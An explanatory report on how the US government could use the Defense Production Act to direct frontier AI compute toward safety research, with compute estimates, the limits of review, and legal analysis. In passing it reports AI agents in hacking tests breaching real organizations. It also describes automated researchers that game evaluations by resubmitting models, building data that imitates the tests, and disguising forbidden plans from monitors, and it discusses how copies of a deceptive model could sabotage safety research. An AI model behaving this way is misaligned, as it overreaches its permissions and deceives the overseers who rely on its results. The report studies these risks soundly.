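# Emergency government powers to direct frontier compute toward safety work

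## What directing compute toward safety work would mean

The most capable AI models train and run on very large clusters of specialized processors, and private companies own the biggest of these clusters. In an AI crisis, such as a developer losing control of a model, a government might want to direct these clusters, and the AI systems that can do research on them, to work on making AI safe, rather than only shutting machines down. In the United States, discussion of this idea centers on laws that Congress passed for other emergencies, above all the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. American law matters most because the United States has more large AI data centers than any other country, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them through satellite images and permits.

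### Who holds the machines

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips on which companies train and run the most capable models. AI chips are processors built for that work, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Because their speeds differ a lot, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably to a little over 1 million, though Epoch AI calls its company figures tentative.

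Neither company owns much of this compute. They rent it, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own what they use. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, Oracle owns the chips and a different company operates the facility, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. A government that wants those chips must first decide whether to address its order to Oracle, to the operator, which controls access to the building, or to OpenAI, which has the researchers and the models.

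Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that rank posts and advertisements. Under an emergency order, the government could draw on either pool. Taking chips from a frontier training run would slow that developer down as well as supply safety researchers, while taking them from an advertising system would add safety research without changing the race between developers.

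### 216 million chip-hours

Suppose the government orders a company to reserve 100,000 AI chips for safety work for 90 days. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, so the order comes to

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours.

How much compute an order for 100,000 chips would provide depends on the type of chip. In September 2024 the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. By November 2026 the Abilene campus held an estimated 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in eight buildings, although Epoch AI only inferred from construction progress that the last two were running. An order for 100,000 H100s would equal about a tenth of that campus's compute.

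The order would take more compute if it were for newer chips. The chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* show that Abilene's last two buildings added 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents, so each B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. An order for B300s would fill two of the eight buildings almost exactly. OpenAI would lose a quarter of its Abilene compute for three months, which is equivalent to losing the whole campus for about three weeks. The lost capacity would be around 15% of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which would be painful but nowhere near a seizure of the industry.

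The 216 million is also an upper limit. Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, because machines sit idle or need maintenance. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also notes that operators can run many workloads side by side at a large site or divide it among several users. An order covering only part of a campus may therefore be physically possible.

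### Automated research labor and safety work

AI systems could use some of the reserved chips to do safety research as agents, which is called automated research labor. A model receives a goal, writes code, launches an experiment, reads the result and tries again, with varying amounts of human direction. Both the agents and their experiments need compute.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates this split. In the scenario's June 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its model and 25% for experiments. Without its human researchers, the work would go half as fast. The figures are fictional, but the division is real, and it exposes a gap in the simple proposal to reserve chips. Reserving chips gives a government the compute for experiments. To run automated researchers, it also needs a capable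 model, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) belong to a developer who may not own any of the reserved chips.

Safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliable, secure and answerable to people, rather than more capable. Typical examples are testing whether a model misbehaves when tempted and apparently unobserved, probing its internals for signs of deception, training it to keep its written reasoning honest, and protecting its weights from theft.

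Safety work is hard to separate from capability research. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain retires a dangerous model and builds a more transparent one, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for its predecessor. A few months later, the same line of work produces Safer-3, which speeds it up 200-fold. The purpose of all this work was safety, but it produced a far more powerful system than the one OpenBrain had shut down.

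A company could use the same ambiguity to justify building a stronger model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) describes a fictional developer whose safety team asks for a slowdown. The leadership refuses, arguing that it needs the stronger model to solve the safety problems before a less careful rival catches up. An emergency order that defined safety work only by its purpose would let that developer carry on much as before.

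### Five things a state might do

Two proposals for emergency powers would let the government halt AI activity, but the owner of the chips would still decide what to use them for next. Under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, the government's first response when developers start to lose control of AI research would be to stop development of the dangerous system, secure the weights and bring AI and national security experts together, all within 48 hours. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a milder version in which companies would report an incident within 24 hours and a government agency would coordinate emergency containment where needed.

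A state can also give its own orders priority. Under the DPA, the government can issue a rated order, which a company must accept and perform ahead of its other business. The government would buy the 216 million chip-hours from a cloud provider, whose other customers would have to wait.

Redirection interferes more with the company's affairs. The government changes what privately owned compute is used for without changing who owns it. The order for 100,000 chips is an example. Under the DPA, it would most naturally be a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders.

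The state can instead requisition a data center, which means compulsorily taking the property, or the use of it, in return for payment. Officials, or a contractor they choose, would then run the data center and would have to learn how to operate it.

Lastly, a state can use compute it already controls. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory on which government researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model. With such a reserve, the government could start a safety program without commandeering private resources.

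"Directing compute toward safety" covers the last four of these actions, but only when the state assigns the capacity to safety work. Redirection is the clearest case. The public reserve Lehane had in mind, for cyber defense and other security missions, would not count unless its duties also included safety research. A halt on its own does not count because it produces no research, though it may free chips that a later order redirects.

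Some people would halt frontier AI activity without redirecting the compute to safety work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an internationally coordinated halt until the field has good reason to think it can proceed safely, which they say could take decades of research. They consider a US national AI project unacceptably dangerous, but one of their open questions about such a project is what research it should have ready for AI systems once those systems can automate safety research. The disagreement is over whether anyone can trust the AI systems that would do the work. If those systems are the source of the emergency, a government that gives them 100,000 chips for safety research makes the problem worse. But older or better-understood models may be able to do useful research, in which case a halt alone would waste the chips when that research is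 most urgent.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of several pieces of writing, none of which fully sets it out. Wasil and colleagues examined three emergencies (loss of control, theft of a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons) and recommended written plans, agreed triggers and regular drills. Their 48-hour list for loss of control doesn't include using the stopped machines for other work. They expected that over the following weeks to years the United States would probably nationalize AI development and seek an arrangement with other countries, perhaps a single international project for cautious research. The government would then direct compute toward safety because it had taken over AI development as a whole.

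Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, came closer. She assumed a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field), without endorsing one, and asked how to make it less dangerous. One of her seven safety features is a plan for automated research. A board would set limits on what the AI systems may do, human oversight would grow as the research sped up, and the project would prepare agendas for using automated systems to improve safety as well as capabilities. In a footnote, she says the DPA might let the executive compel contracts and control the distribution of computing resources so thoroughly that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The footnote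 discusses the DPA as a way to centralize development and does not connect it to the safety agendas.

*AI 2027* is the source people are most likely to remember as having the president use the DPA for safety. In August 2027 of the story, the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the law if America's lead over China is threatened. Under the plan, the government would take the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In November 2027, in the slower of the two endings, the president uses the DPA to effectively shut down the rival projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain has just spent a month training a weaker and more transparent model, and it needs to protect its lead.

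So the compute moves between companies to keep one of them ahead. This helps safety indirectly, because a developer with a big lead has time to be careful. Neither passage requires OpenBrain to use the extra chips for safety research. In the terms used above, the August plan is a requisition, and the November transaction combines a halt with a forced sale.

Two footnotes further weaken the episode as a precedent. The transfer is politically and legally possible only because the losing companies cooperate. They bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return their leaders get places in the merged organization. Of the 70% of world compute that the United States holds in the story, only 50% is practical to combine, because the rest sits in small clusters, serves critical purposes or is hard to secure properly. The writers also state that they are not recommending the slower ending.

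### Why the question became practical in 2026

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, predicts that government will come under intense pressure to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. It also predicts that AI companies will not be fully nationalized but will end up in the same category as uranium miners.

Pausing some AI training can free a great many chips for safety work, and two companies paused some of theirs in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then paused part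 of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies themselves decided when to stop and what to run in the meantime.

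## What redirected compute could produce

OpenAI's summer pause shows how a company reassigns freed chips without outside direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reinforcement-learning experiments (which train a model by rewarding successful behavior) on its advanced Astra models continued on a smaller scale between July 20 and August 6, and most of that compute went to testing safety and security improvements. On August 7 the company restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra-class work lost another 59.2% of its chips, but work on other models grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. An emergency order that only takes compute away from dangerous work would probably shift it to the company's next research priority, so the order has to specify the new use.

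### From chips to a fix

Compute produces safety in four steps. AI agents run on some of the chips and use the rest for experiments. The experiments yield candidate methods, such as a new way to train a model not to lie. People or other AI systems check whether the methods work, and a laboratory adopts the good ones in its own models. More chips speed up the first step directly. The later steps can stall even with more chips, because the agents may have poor ideas, there may be too few reviewers, or a fix that works on a small test model may fail on the model that caused the emergency.

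Even in the first step, the value of extra compute depends on the size of the experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each candidate method about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. Their agents produced 1,601 methods, so the training took roughly 800 chip-hours, which 100,000 such chips could supply in half a minute. Leaving aside the compute for running the agents and scoring the results, the 216 million chip-hours in the running example would be enough for 432 million experiments of this size, more than anyone could use.

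But Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one such experiment used 1,000 chips for three days, it would take 72,000 chip-hours, and the order would provide enough compute for 3,000 such experiments. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute could run only 300. Extra chips therefore matter most for long experiments on large models, but most published evidence comes from short experiments on small ones.

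The order would also be large compared with the compute companies now use for safety work. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. If research used half of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025 (an assumption to illustrate scale), safety work would have used about 30,000. An order for 100,000 H100s would more than triple that.

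### Failures that a test can score

Automated researchers do best on problems where a computer can score the answer. Chen and colleagues picked ten known model failures that a computer can score, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests hidden in a trick prompt. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

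The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, closes 75% of the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five tests, so a method that did very well on two tests but left a third unchanged scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

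For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues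 do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Two other Anthropic projects offer similar evidence. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues argue that a shortage of people holds alignment research back, because there are far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, automated labor would ease that shortage.

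However, more agents don't necessarily produce more ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the simulated conversations, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project give each safety agenda its own team, since nobody knows which will succeed. The same advice applies to a large group of agents that would otherwise converge on one approach.

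The closest evidence on adoption comes from a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is impressive for two and a half days' work, and a 90-day order would leave time for many such runs. But Chen and colleagues measured only the same ten failures, and they didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further training. A laboratory would want to check that before relying on the fix, and would need its own staff to do so.

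### Research that depends on judgment

An emergency may well involve a failure that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their approach, because their agents need a benchmark to improve against. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Logs from an incident like the Hugging Face attack could supply these examples, so building the test might be the first job for the reserved chips. Someone would still have to judge whether the test captures what went wrong.

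Agents have done badly at research that requires this sort of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission and rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

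The agents did all the engineering without human help but struggled to judge what counted as an answer. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

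Both agents also finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. This is the most direct evidence that compute wasn't holding them back. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. The result is a reason to doubt that agents could run an open-ended safety program alone in 2026, but it is weak evidence of what they could do in 2027.

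OpenAI's experience fits this picture. Over the first half of 2026, its agents' success rate rose for tasks of every length, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

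Redirected compute could also produce a result that looks right but isn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that people can't supervise well, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. AI agents doing these tasks could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human reviewers notice, even if no agent intends any harm. Such errors would be especially harmful in an emergency, because a government that wrongly believes it has a solution may let the developer restart a dangerous model that it could otherwise have kept switched off.

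### How much people can check

Suppose that each reserved chip can serve ten agents. The 100,000 chips would then run a million agents. Suppose also that it takes a person six minutes to check what one agent produces in a day. In an eight-hour day a reviewer could check 80 agents, and 1,000 reviewers could check 80,000, or 8% of the total. All of these inputs are assumptions, but the formula makes it easy to change them:

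share checked = (reviewers × 480 minutes ÷ minutes per check) ÷ (chips × agents per chip)

| Assumption changed | Daily outputs to check | Daily checks possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 8% |
| One agent per chip | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| A fifth of the chips run agents, the rest run experiments | 200,000 | 80,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 reviewers | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 80% |
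| 30 minutes per check | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| 160 minutes per check | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Automatic screening discards 95% | 50,000 | 80,000 | 100% of what remains |

Giving a fifth of the chips to agents, roughly the split in *AI 2027*, is more realistic than giving them all. But six minutes of review is probably too short for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues note that experts took days to review a paper in depth. If a review takes two eight-hour days and covers six days of an agent's work, each day of output needs 160 minutes of review, and 1,000 reviewers could check 0.3% of the agents' output. More productive agents would lower that share further, because each day's output would take longer to read.

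A million agents would also be far beyond current experience. Soni reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. At six minutes per agent, 375 people could check them all in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. If the agents in the example ran around the clock, they would do 3,000 eight-hour days of work for each day of a reviewer's work.

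Automated systems do nearly all the checking of Anthropic's 30,000 agents. One monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system looks for problems afterwards and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. Both systems check for dangerous behavior, so they wouldn't catch a harmless agent that produced a worthless result.

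How much it matters that reviewers can read only 8% of the results depends on whether the results come with a reliable score. If they do, reviewers can examine only the highest-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, but a user would need to study only the best few for each failure. Without a score, reviewers don't know which 8% to read. A random sample would still reveal common faults. If 2.4% of a million daily outputs involved cheating, the rate Chen and colleagues detected, 24,000 would be bad, and a random 8% sample would contain about 1,900 of them. That would be enough to show that something is wrong with the agents, but about 22,000 bad results would go unread.

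AI reviewers could reject some of the weak work first. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' two papers, and the human authors agreed. This is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so the experiments don't show whether the reviewers would recognize a good one.

Human review is already slowing some work down. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, it has become the new bottleneck for code at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law. This rule from computing says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

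1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose people need to do 20% of a safety project, mainly choosing questions and checking results. If agents do the other 80% fifty times faster, the whole project goes 4.6 times faster. If more compute lets the agents work a hundred times faster, the overall speedup rises only to 4.8. More compute can't raise it above 5 unless people hand some of their work to agents or more reviewers join.

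Actual research speedups seem to show the same kind of loss. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. METR's own figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it covers well-specified tasks, where results are easy to verify. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress.

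METR's findings partly support and partly weaken the case for an emergency order. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which suggests that capable models and skilled people matter more than additional chips. But it also saw no clear limit that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

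### When the researchers share the fault

If a model is deceiving its developers, asking copies of it to study deception looks like a bad idea. The copies could hide good ideas, falsify results or design a fix that leaves the fault in place. They might also miss the fault unintentionally, because they share the original model's blind spot.

Chen and colleagues' monitoring gives some idea of what ordinary cheating looks like. Of the 39 cases they confirmed, 26 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents and the monitor that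 approved their code were also all Claude Opus 4.8, so a shared blind spot could have let a bad method through.

Large teams could make this worse. In a study summarized on Anthropic's alignment blog, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. An order that put a million agents to work would rely on teams.

The model doing the research could be different from the one being studied. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 shows that a less capable model can help align a more capable one. However, both come from Anthropic, and similar training could have given them the same problem. A government with access to several companies' models could have one developer's model study another's, which would make a shared fault less likely.

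Chen and colleagues also suggest giving the agents only tasks where a fixed test decides whether they have succeeded, so that an agent can't win approval with a persuasive argument. This limits the damage but doesn't remove it, since a hostile agent could still hold back its best ideas or add a behavior that the tests don't cover. The restriction also rules out much of the research that a new kind of emergency would call for.

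The most promising reply is to have automated researchers improve the checks themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that they could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research, including ways to detect scheming (an AI pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own ends). People can verify some of this work themselves, which makes the approach less circular than it sounds. For example, they can deliberately build a model that misbehaves and see whether a proposed detector catches it. A detector that passes could still miss a fault that arose naturally, so these tests build confidence gradually, and 90 days may not be long enough. Still, this is a better first use of suspect models than asking them whether a system is safe.

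### Telling safety work from capability work

Anthropic's accounts show that a company can divide its research into safety and capability work, but only with a rule for work that is both. In the July sample, safety work made up 12% of the research that AI carried out, twice its share of all research compute. When work served both purposes equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which makes the safety figures conservative. A company under a government order to use 216 million chip-hours for safety would instead want to count every shared project as safety work. It could then meet much of the order with research it already planned to do.

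The researchers' methods alone wouldn't show whether their work is safety or capability research. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues describe, agents train small models to answer questions better. Chen and colleagues' agents did nearly the same thing with safety tests. If someone replaced those tests with harder mathematics problems, the same agents on the same chips would be doing capability research. Some of the ten failures, such as inventing facts and following malicious instructions in a web page, are also ordinary product defects, so reducing them makes a model easier to sell as well as safer.

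Measuring the work's effects is a better guide than asking about its purpose. An emergency order could reverse Chen and colleagues' capability check and withhold approval from methods that significantly increase a model's general abilities. The order would also need separate tests for hacking and AI research, where gains would be most dangerous.

Safety work is easiest to distinguish from capability work when it doesn't improve a model at all, such as auditing an existing model, monitoring agents for misconduct or protecting weights from theft. The distinction is least clear for the automated laboratory itself, because a company that spent 90 days refining one for safety research could use it for capability research afterward. One such refinement, letting agents read each other's results, raised the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy from 17.1% to 23.3%, though each figure comes from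 a single run.

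## Priority and allocation orders under the Defense Production Act

A company has to follow a government's rule for separating safety work from capability work only if the order containing that rule has a legal basis. The most commonly cited basis is section 101 of the Defense Production Act, part of Title I, which Congress first enacted during the Korean War. Section 101 is well suited to buying computing time, but it helps the government less with unreleased models and very little with human researchers.

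### Three powers in one section

Section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president do three things:

- require a company to perform contracts that promote the national defense ahead of its other contracts;
- require any person the president finds capable of the work to accept such a contract and perform it;
- allocate materials, services and facilities, using whatever method, conditions and amounts the president thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

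Priority and compulsory acceptance both work through a purchase made as a rated order. Allocation lets the government tell a company how to distribute or use what it has without a purchase, and section 101 doesn't mention payment. Until Congress amended the section in 1991, the president could allocate only materials and facilities, so a government wanting computing time would have had to treat it as the use of a building.

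None of these powers transfers ownership. The long title of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* also mentions requisitioning, but that power has expired.

### What counts as national defense

All three powers depend on the term "national defense", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity. The term also includes emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection and restoration. AI safety isn't on the list, so the government would have to connect its research program to something that is.

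Protecting critical infrastructure is probably the best connection. The Act defines critical infrastructure as physical or cyber-based systems so vital that damage to them would debilitate national security, including the economy and public health. If escaped AI agents were attacking hospitals or power companies, research on how to stop them would directly relate to protecting those systems. Emergency preparedness is nearly as good a connection. The DPA borrows that term from the Stafford Act, the federal disaster law, which counts accidents and man-made events as hazards as well as natural disasters. Homeland security is a worse fit for a model that escapes by accident, because the examples in its definition all concern terrorist attacks. It could still cover the theft of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

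Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of "national defense" in 1994, infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. These additions toward civilian emergencies help the government's case, but that case weakens as the threat becomes less specific. If researchers discovered that several models behave deceptively, but none had yet carried out an attack, the government could call alignment research preparation for an emergency. A company would answer that almost any research into a new technology prepares for something going wrong, and that Congress wouldn't have listed specific purposes if it had meant to cover all such research.

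### Chips, computing time and models

Once a national defense program exists, most of what it needs from the AI industry falls under "materials, services and facilities". The Act defines all three using the word "includes", so the listed examples are not exhaustive. AI chips are materials, which include components and products. A data center is a facility, which includes every type of building except farms, places of worship and private homes. The term also covers services relating to the building's use.

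Computing time is best described as a service. The Act defines services to include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the use of a "critical technology item". The president may designate any technology as critical if it is essential to the national defense, and materials that use it then become critical technology items. So if the president designated AI, the chips that run it would become critical technology items, and operating them for a customer would be a service. A clause that Congress added in 2009 does not require a designation, since it covers any effort needed for national defense programs in general.

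Access to a released model is a service for the same reasons, and developers already sell it by the amount used. The weights are harder to classify. The definition of materials extends to technical information "ancillary to the use of" a product, but a model's weights aren't ancillary to the use of the chips. The government could call the weights a product. Or it could avoid the problem by leaving them with the developer and ordering the developer to run its own agents on the reserved chips, which would again be a service.

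Alignment research can be a service too, but it is awkward to order because a rated order must include a delivery date, and nobody can promise a fix for deceptive behavior by a set date. The government could instead order a fixed amount of work, such as 10,000 agent-days of tests on a particular model with a written report each week. It would receive the tests and reports, but they might not contain anything useful.

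### Researchers and research agents

The government can't use the DPA to draft researchers. The priority power covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment", so the president can't require an engineer to leave a company for a government laboratory. The government may order a research service from the company, and the company may assign its staff to the work, but those staff remain free to resign. The company also can't use a rating to recruit replacements, because the Commerce Department's regulation excludes employment contracts from the rated orders a company places with its suppliers.

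The exclusion appears in the priority clause but not in the allocation clause, so on a very literal reading the president could allocate the services of individual people. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would create the labor draft that Congress had ruled out a few lines earlier.

The Act's exclusion for contracts of employment almost certainly doesn't cover AI agents. The Act doesn't define such a contract, but it defines a person to include individuals, companies, associations and state or local governments. An AI agent is none of these, so it can't be a party to a contract of employment. The government would be ordering access to a model, which is a service, or time on the machines that run it. The exclusion protects people from compulsory work, so a developer would have a weak argument that Congress meant to stop the government from commanding research labor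 regardless of who or what performs it.

The DPA becomes more powerful as AI systems take over more research. A government that commandeered a laboratory's equipment in 2010 would have needed the researchers' consent to get any research done with it. When AI systems do the research, the government can order much of it along with the equipment. The DPA's exclusion of employment contracts still matters wherever the work depends on people, so the government would have to find willing reviewers for the AI systems' results.

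### Controlling the civilian market

Section 101(b) adds a condition for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship.

An order for 100,000 H100s probably doesn't need this finding, because it would take about 0.5% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and leave the rest for other customers. A freeze on all large cloud contracts while officials decided who should get the chips probably would need it.

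The government might argue that 101(b) never applies to computing time, because the condition mentions only materials and computing time is a service. But the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and the government has treated the two together before. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment for COVID-19 met the condition, and he gave the health secretary control over the distribution of such materials, "including applicable services". The finding took one sentence and came five days after he declared a national emergency. Because such a finding is easy to make, a careful government would include one in a compute order even if its lawyers thought it unnecessary.

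### Who issues the order

Presidents have delegated most of these decisions. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, separates the power to decide whether a program promotes the national defense from the power to issue orders for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) sets out the division. The secretary of defense decides for military programs, the secretary of energy for energy programs, and the secretary of homeland security for nearly everything else. The Commerce Department can issue orders for all materials, services and facilities that the executive order doesn't assign to another department. These include AI chips and cloud computing. Electricity falls to the Energy Department, so an order that required extra power for a data center would involve a third agency.

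An AI safety program would start with a written determination, most likely from Homeland Security. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would then act under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation (15 C.F.R. part 700). Commerce has also authorized five agencies that often buy for defense programs, including the Pentagon and Homeland Security, to place rated orders themselves.

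The regulation doesn't apply to communications services that come under a separate executive order. A cloud provider would struggle to show that computing is a communications service. But the exception could cover the network links between the data center and researchers elsewhere, in which case the government would need a different power to get priority on those links.

### Ratings and deadlines

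A rated order carries one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. According to the 2025 text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, a valid order has four parts:

- the rating, with a code for the program it supports;
- a delivery date or dates;
- the signature of someone authorized to place the order;
- a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the company must follow the regulation.

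The delivery date needs care because unused chip-hours can't be saved for later. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date. The government could sign one 90-day contract without fixed dates and send weekly orders under it that specify them. But each weekly order would count as rated only from the day the company received it, so another agency's rated order could claim the capacity first. A set-aside avoids this by holding the capacity until the weekly orders arrive.

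The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can require an answer within six hours if a hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent. *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), notes that part 700 changed in July 2026, so anyone drafting an order should check these deadlines against the current text.

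The company's six hours to answer an order fit within the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for the first response to a loss of control, but the six hours begin only when the company receives the order. If officials had not already written the determination and the contract, they would probably take much longer to prepare the order than the company would take to answer it.

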